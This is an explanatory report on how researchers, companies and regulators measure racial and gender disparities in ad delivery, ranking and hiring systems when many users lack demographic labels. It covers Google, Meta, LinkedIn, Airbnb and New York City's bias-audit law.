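Most advertisers do not have voter lists or BISG and rely on the platform's own labels. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that used Google search ads to promote a website that gives small business owners information on taxes, grants and other support. Because women own fewer businesses than men, the agency wanted men and women to see the ads equally often.

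The agency ran two campaigns with the same ads and keywords, each with an average budget of $65 a day. Google's software set bids to get as many clicks as possible in one campaign and as many "conversions" as possible in the other. A conversion meant that someone clicked on a useful link after reaching the website.

The researchers first analysed 31 weeks of results from April to November 2024. They measured skew as the male share of users with a gender label:

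male share = men / (men + women)

This formula excludes unknown users because the agency had no target for them. A share of 0.5 is parity, and the researchers counted a campaign as reaching it if the 99% confidence interval included 0.5.

The click campaign consistently favoured men. Men were more likely to click on the ads, so showing the ads to them was a good way to get more clicks. The conversion campaign did not consistently favour either gender.

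### Splitting the budget

An advertiser can counter gender skew by replacing one campaign with two that have equal budgets, one for men and one for women. But this excludes everyone whose gender is unknown, and Google does not let advertisers target only those users.

Corpus and Koenecke instead used four campaigns in two alternating pairs. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and unknown users. In the second pair, one campaign targeted men and the other targeted women and unknown users. The researchers varied the days and times when each pair ran so that the campaigns would not bid against each other for the same users. The test ran for six weeks in January and February 2025.

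The table shows the male share under each kind of targeting, with 99% confidence intervals in brackets where the paper's text includes them.

| Campaign and measure | Everyone (31 weeks) | One gender plus unknown (6 weeks) | One gender only (6 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks: spending | 0.563 (0.550–0.576) | 0.532 (0.495–0.568) | 0.499 |
| Clicks: impressions | 0.550 (0.548–0.554) | 0.547 (0.533–0.561) | 0.522 (0.510–0.534) |
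| Conversions: impressions | 0.486 (0.480–0.491) | 0.494 (0.478–0.511) | 0.526 (0.508–0.543) |

An impression is one showing of an ad, so impressions measure who received the information better than spending does. In the click campaign, including unknown users lowered the male share of impressions by only 0.003, well within the margin of error. At the scale of the original campaign, that would mean about 400 more impressions for women, compared with over 4,000 more if the agency targeted only users with a known gender.

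The result for spending is better but uncertain. The male share fell from 0.563 to 0.532. The researchers describe this as parity because the new confidence interval includes 0.5, but the interval also includes the original 0.563. The fall would probably be statistically significant at the conventional 95% confidence level, but not at the 99% level the study uses elsewhere.

The definition of parity also makes short tests look successful. A campaign with little data has a wide confidence interval, which is more likely to include 0.5 even if the campaign is still skewed.

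In the conversion campaign, which was already close to parity, the version with unknown users came closest to 0.5, but the change was again within the margin of error. The single-gender version overcorrected and favoured men.

The researchers did not run the original campaigns at the same time for comparison, so some of the changes may reflect differences between winter and the rest of the year. They also had too little money to separately test a split that excluded unknown users, so they estimated its performance from the single-gender halves of the alternating pairs.

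### Why equal budgets did not produce equal delivery

When the agency targets men and unknown users together, Google decides how much to spend on each group. Suppose the men's and women's campaigns each have $100 and both include unknown users. If Google spends $30 of the men's budget and $40 of the women's budget on unknown users, it spends $70 on men and $60 on women. The male share of spending, excluding unknown users, is then 0.54, although the agency divided its money equally.

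Women also cost more to reach in the split campaigns. In the single-gender version of the click campaign, men and women received almost the same amount of money, but men still saw 52.2% of the ads, which implies that an impression for a woman cost about 10% more. To equalise impressions at those prices, the agency would have needed to spend about 52% of its budget on women. Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the budgets as prices change, but they did not do so in this test.

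Including unknown users narrowed the price gap between men and women. Targeting everyone cost least per 1,000 impressions, targeting one gender plus unknown users cost more, and targeting one gender alone cost most. An agency with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between reaching more people and controlling who they are. A simpler argument for including unknown users is that they should be able to see ads for a public service.

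### Who are the unknown users?

The male share leaves out users of unknown gender, so the real skew may be different. Corpus and Koenecke simulated the missing genders 1,000 times under each of several assumptions. In one, half of the unknown users were men. In another, their male share was the same as among labelled users, or about 55% in the click campaign. In a third, it was 58%, the market research firm SimilarWeb's estimate for all Google users.

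Under most assumptions, the skew was smaller with the split budget than in the original campaign, and the estimates were similar to those for labelled users alone. When more of the unknown users were men, the estimated skew towards men was larger.

These assumptions cover a narrow range. Suppose unknown users saw 20% of the ads in the original click campaign. The overall male share would be 0.54 if half of them were men, and about 0.56 if 58% were. It would be 0.44 if they were all women and 0.64 if they were all men. For the ads to have reached men and women equally, about 70% of the unknown users would have to be women. That seems unlikely, so the simulations still support the finding that the original campaign favoured men.

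They are much weaker evidence that including unknown users reduced the skew in impressions. If unknown users again saw 20% of the ads, and their male share was just 1.5 percentage points higher in the split campaigns than in the original one, the small improvement among labelled users would disappear. The simulations also assume that every unknown user is either a man or a woman, although Google classifies some nonbinary users as unknown.

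### What a version for race would require

The experiment concerns gender, so it provides no evidence about whether Google's ads reach Black users less often. It did not measure income either. Corpus and Koenecke base their suggestion that unknown users tend to be poorer on earlier research about data brokers.

An agency could not repeat the experiment for race with Google's tools, because Google has no race labels and restricts the use of race in personalised advertising. The agency would need the race of individual residents, a way to show ads to them, and a report of how many people in each group saw the ads. To use BISG, it would probably have to buy residents' details from brokers. Corpus and Koenecke warn that this would be expensive and could damage public trust.

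It would be easier to find out whether Google labels Black users' gender "unknown" more often than white users'. A researcher might upload separate lists of Black and white voters and compare how many people on each list get that label. But Google can match a voter to a browser only if it knows who is using the browser, so the test would miss people like Denise, who search without logging in. They may be a large part of the unknown category.

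Volunteers would avoid that problem. They could report their race and let researchers record the label that Google gives them on each device, including when they are logged out. If Google's gap matched Experian's, with 21% of Black users and 18% of white users unlabelled, the researchers would need about 2,700 volunteers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also need to recruit people with few devices and little online activity, who are probably the hardest to find.

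## How companies measure racial disparities without race labels

Meta, LinkedIn and Airbnb have each built a system to measure racial disparities without knowing most users' race. Meta and LinkedIn estimate race mainly from surnames and ZIP codes, while Airbnb asks people what race they perceive from first names and photos. Only Airbnb has published a clear disparity. In 2023, booking attempts by guests perceived as Black failed 5.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for guests perceived as white. Meta met its targets for housing ads in 2024, and LinkedIn found no significant disparity in the two systems it reported on. But errors in estimated race could hide real gaps at both companies.

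### How Meta adjusts its ads

In June 2022, Meta settled a US government lawsuit over discriminatory advertising and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it, then changes the ad's bids to make the two groups more similar. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta introduced it for housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads later that year.

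The people who could have seen the ad are those who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Meta calculates each racial group's share of all the ad impressions these people received, and then each group's share of the impressions for this particular ad. The settlement calls the difference between the two sets of shares "variance":

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of all impressions − group's share of this ad's impressions|

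The sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Suppose Black users receive 20% of all impressions but 12% of this ad's, white users receive 50% of all impressions but 58% of this ad's, and the other two groups' shares are the same in both. The variance is then ½ × (8 + 8), or 8%.

Meta estimates race by applying BISG to surnames and ZIP codes, and assigns a user to a group if the estimated probability for that group reaches 50%. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* does not explain how Meta treats users when no group reaches 50%. Meta leaves out impressions if it does not know the user's ZIP area or if too few people live there for BISG to work well.

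Meta uses the gender people report and ignores users whose gender is unknown. If Denise listed no gender on her Facebook account, Meta would leave her out when comparing men and women, but could still count her when comparing racial groups.

Meta also adds random noise to the number of impressions for each racial group. This is a form of differential privacy, which uses randomness to make it hard to tell whether a result includes a particular person's data.

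To change who sees an ad, Meta adjusts its bid in the auction for each ad space. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $4, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.10, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.12. If Meta raises the housing ad's bid by half, its total value rises to 0.14 and it wins. A machine learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid. The model receives only a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, not the user's race or gender.

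### Meta's compliance results

The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads that must have a variance of at most 10% and the share that must have a variance of at most 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met all of these targets between May and August 2024.

| Measure | Target (300 or more impressions) | Result | Target (over 1,000 impressions) | Result |
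|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |

Guidehouse recalculated these results from totals that Meta supplied and tested Meta's method on artificial data. It did not run its own ads, so it had limited ways to check whether the totals were right. Meta proposed Guidehouse for this role and pays it, with the government's consent.

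An ad can meet the targets even if it is never shown to anyone in a small group. If Black users make up 8% of the eligible audience's impressions and none of the ad's, the variance is only 8%. Errors in BISG could also make larger differences look smaller. In the North Carolina example of an ad audit, the skew measured using inferred race was about a third of the true skew. At that rate, a true variance of 15% would be measured as about 5%.

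Another weakness is that the targets count impressions rather than people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by gender. The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many people see it. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads on Meta, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet a target of 81% while leaving most impressions unadjusted. There is no evidence that it has done this.

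The Justice Department announced that court oversight of the settlement would run until 27 June 2026. In a paper published shortly before that date, Corpus and Koenecke still described the system as in use.

### An outside test of Meta's system

Imana, Shen, Heidemann and Korolova tested the system in 2025 by running the same ads with and without it. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers switched the system on by declaring ads as housing ads, although none of them was for housing. Each ad ran for a day with a budget of $20 and targeted 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure race and half to measure gender.

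The system reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance had less room to improve because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system.

The researchers did not know what racial mix Meta was aiming for, so they used the average mix of the ads that ran with the system on as the target. This favours the system, because those ads helped set the target. But the average was 42% Black, close to the 43% the researchers estimated from the number of voters Meta could match to accounts, so it was probably about right.

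Ads that ran with the balancing system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, so the system did not simply move ads from one group to the other. One of these four tests compared Black and white users, and the other three compared men and women.

Some of the extra cost may have other causes. The paired ads went to different samples of voters, so they may have faced different competition. The test also cannot separate the effect of this system from the effects of anything else Meta does differently with housing ads.

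The researchers then split the $20 equally between four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. These campaigns usually reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. So balanced delivery does not have to reduce reach, though an advertiser would need to know people's race to copy this method.

Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit ads seems much weaker than the housing version. When the researchers declared the hair product ad a housing ad, 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they declared it a job or credit ad, the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without the system. This comparison used only one ad, repeated with three audiences.

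### LinkedIn's weighted estimates

LinkedIn uses BISG to check whether its AI systems work equally well for different racial groups. It combines the BISG estimates with the self-reported race of about 6% of its US members. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the current method, which builds on a method that Badrinarayanan and colleagues published in 2024. Members can opt out.

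LinkedIn considered guessing members' race from their affiliations, but it did not want to assign anyone a race, and affiliations can be misleading. It also tried adjusting the self-reported data to represent all members. The adjusted data showed the correct direction of disparities but did not reliably measure their size.

LinkedIn weights members by their estimated probability of belonging to each racial group instead of applying a threshold, so it would not classify Marcus as unknown. But Osoba and colleagues warn that the measured gaps shrink towards zero if many members have uncertain estimates like his.

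As one of three protections for members' data, LinkedIn replaces 5.26% of self-reported answers with another race chosen at random, so nobody can be sure that a particular answer is real.

Second, it lowers any probability above 82.5% to below that level and spreads the difference among the other groups, because a probability of 100% would reveal that a member had answered the survey. Even a member who reported being Black therefore has a weight below 82.5% in the Black group, which also makes gaps look smaller.

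Third, LinkedIn encrypts the data while combining it. One team holds the race probabilities and another holds the results of the AI system being tested. Encryption lets the teams match records and calculate group totals without either seeing a member's identity, race probabilities and test results together. LinkedIn then deletes the individual records. Unlike the other two protections, encryption has almost no effect on accuracy. In a test on artificial data, the encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the correct answers.

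### What LinkedIn has found

In a demonstration, LinkedIn estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. In a separate analysis of members who had reported their race, the shares were 34.6% and 33.4%. The gaps were similar, at 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points, but the much higher shares in the second analysis suggest that members who report their race differ from other members.

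LinkedIn has also reported tests of two working AI systems, the first of which ranks members. If members of one group often turn out to be more relevant than the people ranked just above them, the system is probably ranking that group too low. LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and found no significant sign of this in the top six places.

The second system recommends items to members. LinkedIn compared the quality of the system's recommendations for six racial groups and again found no significant difference. However, each group's quality score was less than 80% of the score for the full test data. LinkedIn suspects that the members it could include were unusual, because it had to leave out members outside the US and those in states whose privacy laws restrict this kind of analysis.

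These results are weak evidence that no disparity exists. The paper does not give the groups' scores or the confidence intervals for either system, so readers cannot tell how large a gap the tests could have missed. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates.

LinkedIn also finds a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. If the two groups' results are equally precise, the gap must be about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary significance test would require at the same confidence level. Combining groups could also hide a gap. If the first system ranked Black members too low and Hispanic members too high, the errors could cancel out in the combined result.

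### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to study how guests' perceived race affects their experience in the United States. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbnb judged race from first names and profile photos for a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021. Badrinarayanan and colleagues write that an outside research partner makes these judgements.

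The main measure is the booking success rate, the share of attempts to reserve a listing that end in a confirmed booking. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the latest published figures.

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |

The gap in booking success rates between Black and white guests fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023. The relative difference in failure rates shrank less. Black guests' booking attempts were 46% more likely to fail than white guests' in 2021, and 37% more likely in 2023.

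Airbnb attributes the higher success rates partly to changes in how booking works. It let more guests use Instant Book, which does not require a host's approval, and made pending requests easier for hosts to notice. Such changes can narrow the gap even if hosts' attitudes stay the same.

The gap does not account for other differences between guests, so it is also not a direct measure of discrimination by hosts. In 2022, Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and guests without reviews are less likely to get a booking. Comparing guests with similar reviews would help separate the effect of reviews from that of discrimination by hosts. But if some guests have fewer reviews because of earlier discrimination, that comparison would leave out part of the harm.

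Airbnb's results include guests it cannot classify, but it puts them in the same category as guests of other races. Readers therefore cannot tell how many guests are unclassified or whether those guests' bookings fail more often.

To protect privacy, Airbnb encrypts the data it exchanges with its partner and applies k-anonymity and p-sensitivity. Under k-anonymity, at least k people must share any combination of potentially identifying details in the data. Under p-sensitivity, each such group must include at least p different values of the sensitive trait, such as race. Otherwise, someone who knew that a guest was in a group where everyone was Black could work out the guest's race.

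### What each system can detect

If an AI system treats Marcus worse than a white neighbour with the same surname, Meta cannot use its estimates to link that difference to race, and LinkedIn can link it only if both men have told LinkedIn their race. Airbnb's method could detect the link, because a person looking at their photos would probably put them in different groups.

Meta's and LinkedIn's methods could still detect differences between neighbourhoods, such as when an ad rarely reaches people in mostly Black ones. They can also cover millions of people without anyone looking at each profile.

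Meta's system is the only one of the three that automatically corrects the differences it measures, so errors in its race estimates affect who sees an ad as well as what Meta reports. If it labels many Black users white, it may show an ad to the right number of people labelled Black while still reaching too few Black people.

### Noise and minimum group sizes

Random noise has the largest effect on small groups. Suppose an ad has 200 impressions for white users and 20 for Black users, and the noise changes each count by 10. The count for white users is then off by 5% and the count for Black users by 50%.

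Meta also changes any negative total to zero, since an ad cannot have a negative number of impressions. Guidehouse notes that this can make the variance look smaller for ads with few impressions, but considers the practice reasonable.

Imana, Shen and their co-authors criticise Meta for not telling the public or Guidehouse how much noise it adds, but Guidehouse's report refers to a January 2023 agreement that defines the noise settings. Either way, outside researchers cannot easily tell whether a surprising result comes from noise or from how Meta delivers ads.

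LinkedIn changes some people's self-reported race, and the resulting wrong answers from large groups can outnumber the correct answers from a small one. Each answer has about a 1.05% chance of being changed to any particular other race. The table shows the effect this would have on 100,000 answers.

| True size of group | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers added | Share of the group's answers that are wrong |
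|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 56,843 | 421 | 0.7% |
| 13,000 | 12,316 | 916 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 947 | 1,042 | 52% |

If the smallest group's success rate were 10 percentage points below everyone else's, these answers would show a gap of only about 5 points. For the group of 13,000, they would show a gap of about 9 points. The effect on LinkedIn's final results should be smaller, because most members have a BISG estimate instead of a self-reported race.

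LinkedIn knows how often it changes answers, so it could correct the averages. Badrinarayanan and colleagues list this correction as future work. It would remove the bias, but results for small groups would still be less precise.

Minimum group sizes can also remove small groups from the results altogether. LinkedIn requires a minimum number of records for each test, and Meta leaves out ads whose audiences are too small for its privacy method. With k-anonymity, if only three guests share a combination of details and the minimum is five, the company has to remove their records or make the details less specific.

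Companies can also avoid small groups by combining them, as LinkedIn did in its test of member rankings. That test compares people in neighbouring places on a list, and six racial groups would require comparing 15 pairs of groups. If 13% of the people on a randomly ordered list were Black and 1% were Native American, only about one in 385 neighbouring pairs would include one person from each group. Combining groups makes a shared disadvantage easier to detect, but the combined result cannot show how Native American members fare on their own.

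### Perceived and self-identified race

Perceived race may be better than self-identified race for studying discrimination by hosts, because hosts can react only to what they believe about a guest. Suppose hosts accept 90% of guests they perceive as Black and 95% of those they perceive as white. If they see one in ten Black-identifying guests as white, they accept 90.5% of Black-identifying guests overall. The gap measured by self-identified race would then be 4.5 points, although the gap by perceived race is 5 points.

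This works only if the people labelling the photos see guests as hosts do. Airbnb has changed when hosts see a guest's photo, so the labellers may be using a photo that the host had not seen when deciding. If hosts saw only a first name, labels based on the name alone would be more useful for studying their decisions.

Self-identified race is usually better than perceived race for finding out whether Black people as a group have worse outcomes. Even if a recommendation system never uses a photo, it may use someone's education, job history or contacts, all of which past discrimination may have affected. A Black member whom strangers take for white could therefore still be at a disadvantage, but perceived race would put that member in the wrong group, and BISG might too.

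## Proposed remedies and the law

Most proposed remedies would either give more people a correct label or show more clearly who has none. Better labels usually require more data about people who may have good reasons not to share it, while a ban on inferring race would leave much discrimination undetected. The easiest improvement is for companies to publish how many people they could not label and what happened to those people. New York City requires audits of hiring software to report how many people were unlabelled, but not what happened to them. In 2026, a new federal rule gave American lenders less reason to estimate race, while the EU let more companies use sensitive data to look for bias.

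### Reporting unknown rates by group

Publishing the share of each group left unlabelled would show gaps that don't appear in the overall figures. In the three-area example, the overall results looked good, but Black people were more than four times as likely as white people to be left unlabelled.

But a company needs to know people's race to produce that breakdown. If race is the missing label, the company would have to survey a sample of its unlabelled users or add up their BISG probabilities.

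Judging companies by their unknown rates could also reward careless guessing. A company that gave everyone their most probable label could report no unknown users while labelling many Black people white. Tucker notes that if rules check only accuracy, a company might avoid them by returning no prediction in difficult cases. Regulators would therefore need to know what share of each group receives a label and how accurate those labels are.

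### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires some reporting of applicants whose demographic category is unknown. The law covers private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The method is in the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selected, then divides it by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio. The audit leaves out people whose sex or race is unknown and reports how many there were. The table shows part of the city's example.

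| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Unknown sex or race | 250 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The 250 unknown applicants are about 9% of everyone the tool assessed, which is enough to change the result. If 100 of them were Black and the tool selected 30 of those, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to about 41%. With the rate for white applicants unchanged, the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.79. The city sets no minimum ratio, but US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

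The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection added the count of unknown applicants after public comments, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Readers can see from the count that data is missing, but they also need to know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. With that number, they could narrow the range of possible gaps, as in the job site example.

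The city requires more information about very small groups than about applicants whose category is unknown. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as the 41 Native American applicants do in the city's example. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) criticises this threshold because it can hide Indigenous people and many combinations of race and sex. The auditor must still publish the excluded group's selection rate and justify the exclusion. Neither requirement applies to the 250 applicants whose category is unknown, although there are six times as many of them.

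The example also combines unknown sex with unknown race and leaves both groups out of all its calculations. If Denise gave an employer her race but not her sex, she would be left out of the comparison of Black and white applicants as well as that of men and women. Counting the two groups separately would keep her in the racial comparison and show which information was missing.

### Treating exclusion as a legal harm

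In December 2025, Tucker proposed that laws on biased algorithms should treat exclusion as seriously as bias and discrimination. One US Senate bill, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2023, would make federal agencies that use or oversee AI report on their efforts to reduce "bias, discrimination, and other harms". Tucker would add "exclusion" to the list and require audits to identify people for whom a system lacks the necessary data. Tucker would also add checks for missing data and missing predictions to the EU's AI Act.

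The best argument for this change is that an audit of a system's predictions misses everyone for whom the system makes no prediction. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from Black people and 1,000 from white people, and refuses anyone without a credit score. At the rates in the CFPB's 2015 report, 720 of the Black applicants and 840 of the white applicants would have a score. If the lender approves 75% of the scored applicants in each group, an audit of only those applicants will find no gap in approval rates. But the lender will have approved 54% of all Black applicants and 63% of all white applicants.

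Adding a word to the law would not close that gap. Tucker deliberately does not recommend what a company should do when it finds exclusion. The phrase "other harms" could arguably include exclusion already, so a duty to count missing predictions would probably matter more than the wording. The Senate bill applies to federal agencies, so the change would not directly require Google or a data broker to publish anything.

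Tucker does not expect imputation to solve the problem either, because it fails when a company has no record of someone, and it can reinforce inequality.

On cost, Tucker argues that companies would only have to document failures that already happen, not collect new data or change what their systems do. Many companies already look for missing inputs to improve performance, and ignoring the problem can be expensive if customers leave or sue. These arguments are convincing for a total count of missing predictions, which software can produce automatically, but less so for a count by race, because many companies would first have to find out or estimate people's race.

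### Filling the gaps in credit records

Tucker's case study is the Protecting Your Credit Score Act of 2020, which the House of Representatives passed but the Senate did not take up. The bill was meant to keep wrong information out of credit records but did not deal with missing information, such as rent payments.

Tucker suggests that a future law could require credit bureaus to tell people which missing data might have changed a decision about them. A tenant might learn, for example, that the bureau had no housing history for them. Such disclosure would be inexpensive and would give people something specific to correct, but it would help only those who could supply the missing record.

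Collecting more data would help more people. Adding rent payments could give many Black tenants credit for bills they already pay, but Tucker warns that setting up a reporting system can be too expensive for small landlords and that a legal requirement might raise rents. Nobody knows how much rent reporting would improve credit scores or whether it would reduce racial gaps. It could also hurt tenants who have paid late.

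More complete records might also give a broker Denise's gender or date of birth, but they would not let the broker infer Marcus's race unless they contained a new kind of clue.

The main objection to collecting more data is that companies and governments can use it for other purposes. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that disadvantaged communities already face invasive data collection, often in the name of better services. They cite a tool that US officials built to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020, the government told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to help choose which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

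Tucker accepts that missing data can protect people. In one of the paper's examples, federal officials used public housing data to look for households with undocumented members so they could exclude the whole household. Tucker would therefore apply the proposal only where a prediction benefits the person, and would exempt people who have chosen not to leave data.

Both limits would be hard to apply. A person who avoids banks may have the same empty credit file as a person whom banks have turned away. An up-to-date address that helps someone get a loan can also help an immigration agency find them.

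### Asking people their race

Self-identification gives people control over their label and avoids most of the errors of inference. Andrus and Villeneuve expect it to produce the most accurate but least complete data. Bogen reports that response rates for voluntary questions tend to be low, and that some communities decline or give inaccurate answers more often than others.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of Black users who tell a platform their race when it asks. At LinkedIn, about 6% of US members of all races have done so. Many of the others may have missed the question rather than refused to answer it, because LinkedIn does not ask when people sign up. According to Bogen, members find the survey in their account settings or through prompts in the app.

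People state their race much more often when the question is on a form they already have to fill in. North Carolina asks for race when people register to vote, and about three-quarters of the people in Dong and colleagues' initial data had answered. Voters may also trust a state election office more than a company, so a platform could not assume it would get the same response rate.

Measuring the response rate for Black users is difficult because a company does not know the race of the people who don't answer. Suppose 13% of a site's users are Black, and 4% of them answer, compared with 6.3% of everyone else. The company would see a response rate of 6% and find that 8.7% of the people who answered were Black. It could not tell from those numbers whether Black users were less willing to answer or made up only 8.7% of its users.

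Black users have understandable reasons to decline to disclose their race. Andrus and Villeneuve note that a person's recorded race can be used to discriminate against them, and that a company may later share the data or find a new use for it. They consider it reasonable for members of disadvantaged groups to distrust new data collection. Bogen adds that past harm from official data collection can make people expect more harm. These explanations are plausible, but neither work measures how many Black users decline for each reason.

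Refusing can harm the group as well. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many state and local records omitted patients' race. Andrus and Villeneuve write that this largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were to the virus until the data improved.

Companies might persuade more people to share sensitive data by explaining what it is for. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing such data for fairness checks. Participants gave priority to privacy protection and the type of data collected when they ranked the features of a data-sharing system directly, but the fairness goal and payment mattered more when they chose between realistic scenarios.

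Participants trusted research centres more than companies. Surprisingly, they were also more willing to take part when a check asked for more data and used it more widely, perhaps because they thought such a check would do more good. The participants were Europeans making hypothetical choices, so the results may not apply to Black Americans deciding whether to answer a real company.

The fairness checks in the survey used secure multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Suppose an applicant's answer is stored as 1 for Black and 0 for anything else. A trusted third party picks a random number, such as 37, and splits a stored 1 into two numbers, 1 + 37 = 38 and 1 − 37 = −36. The employer keeps one and the third party keeps the other.

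Neither number reveals the answer on its own, but their average is 1. The two organisations can use a secure calculation to find the hiring rate for Black applicants without revealing anyone's race. Unlike adding random noise, this method does not make the results less accurate for small groups. But in this version the third party receives the original answer, so applicants still have to trust it.

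Payment might also increase response rates, but Bogen warns that it can lead companies to collect more data than they need and to exploit the people they pay. When one contractor offered Māori speakers $45 an hour for voice recordings, advocates for Māori control of Māori data objected. They wanted Māori people to build their own tools, or at least be full partners in the work.

### Keeping probabilities instead of labels

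An auditor who keeps probabilities can include Marcus without deciding whether he is Black. Badrinarayanan and colleagues cite the developers of BISG, who say that assigning each person to one group is simpler but less accurate. A company may not even need a probability for each person. Bogen describes a UK government study that found predictions for larger groups could allow some bias checks without individual demographic data.

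The main objection is that probabilities can hide much of a real gap, as weighting did in the test on North Carolina voters.

Storing probabilities instead of labels still leaves a privacy problem, because a record that gives someone a 95% chance of being Black reveals almost as much as a label. Companies that use probabilities therefore need to limit access to them and delete them after each test.

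### Should companies infer race at all?

A stricter remedy would be to stop inferring people's demographics. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that inference lets a company assign someone to a demographic group without asking or telling them. Asking may make people worry about privacy, which gives companies a reason to infer the answer quietly instead. When people find out, they may react angrily, as many did to Facebook's ethnic affinity categories.

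Inference can also put people in categories that do not fit them. BISG uses the census groups, so it cannot distinguish a Black immigrant from a Black American whose family has lived in the country for centuries. Someone who identifies with more than one race may give different answers in different situations, but a company's guess stays the same. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend letting people update their own data.

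Unlabelled people may also be harder for predatory advertisers to target. A lender can more easily sell bad loans to Black people if a platform offers a "Black" audience. Andrus and Villeneuve cite a survey in which most Facebook users were uncomfortable with a company using sensitive traits to decide what they see.

This protection is limited because a system can group people who behave alike even if nobody names the group. A person without a label can still receive a predatory ad, like those in the audit of college ads, and an auditor without race data might never discover the pattern.

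The strongest argument against a complete ban on demographic inference is that discrimination could go undetected without it. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* (2021) lists hidden discrimination among the risks of not using demographic data. Bogen writes that inference has been central to enforcing US civil rights laws for decades. In consumer credit, where lenders generally may not ask about race, inference is one of the few ways to test for discrimination. Andrus and Villeneuve do not call for a ban either, but they want companies to deal with the risks before collecting demographic data.

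A more practical rule would allow companies to estimate race for fairness tests but not for advertising. It would need to strictly limit access to the estimates, since they could be used for both.

Some tests avoid guessing anyone's race. Bogen suggests comparing results between mostly Black and mostly white ZIP codes, though this would miss any difference in treatment between Black and white residents of the same ZIP code. Another method is to send invented CVs with different names through hiring software. This can show whether a name changes the result, but not how often the software fails because a real applicant's record contains little information.

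### Disparate impact in US lending

In April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule that weakens the case for estimating race in lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Such claims challenge a policy that does not mention race but disproportionately harms one racial group without a legitimate reason. One such policy could be a lender's refusal to consider anyone without a credit score. It is still illegal for lenders to treat applicants differently because of their race.

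The regulation had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977, based on reports Congress issued when it extended the Act to cover race. The CFPB now argues that the Act, unlike some other civil rights laws, has no language about a policy's effects. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, so courts could still disagree with the CFPB. The agency received about 64,500 comments and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule was due to take effect on 21 July 2026, 90 days after its scheduled publication.

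The rule will probably reduce lenders' demand for race proxies. A lender needs to know or estimate applicants' race to find out whether a neutral policy has a disparate impact, but it has less reason to pay for that test if the result no longer creates a legal risk under the Act. The rule could also have a smaller effect in the other direction, by encouraging testing at companies that avoid it for fear that the results will be used against them.

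Other laws still give companies reasons to test. The Supreme Court has upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans. Proxies can help investigators find patterns of deliberate discrimination. Bogen reports that Colorado's insurance regulator proposed requiring insurers to estimate race with BIFSG. However, a 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, so federal agencies are unlikely to create much new demand for testing.

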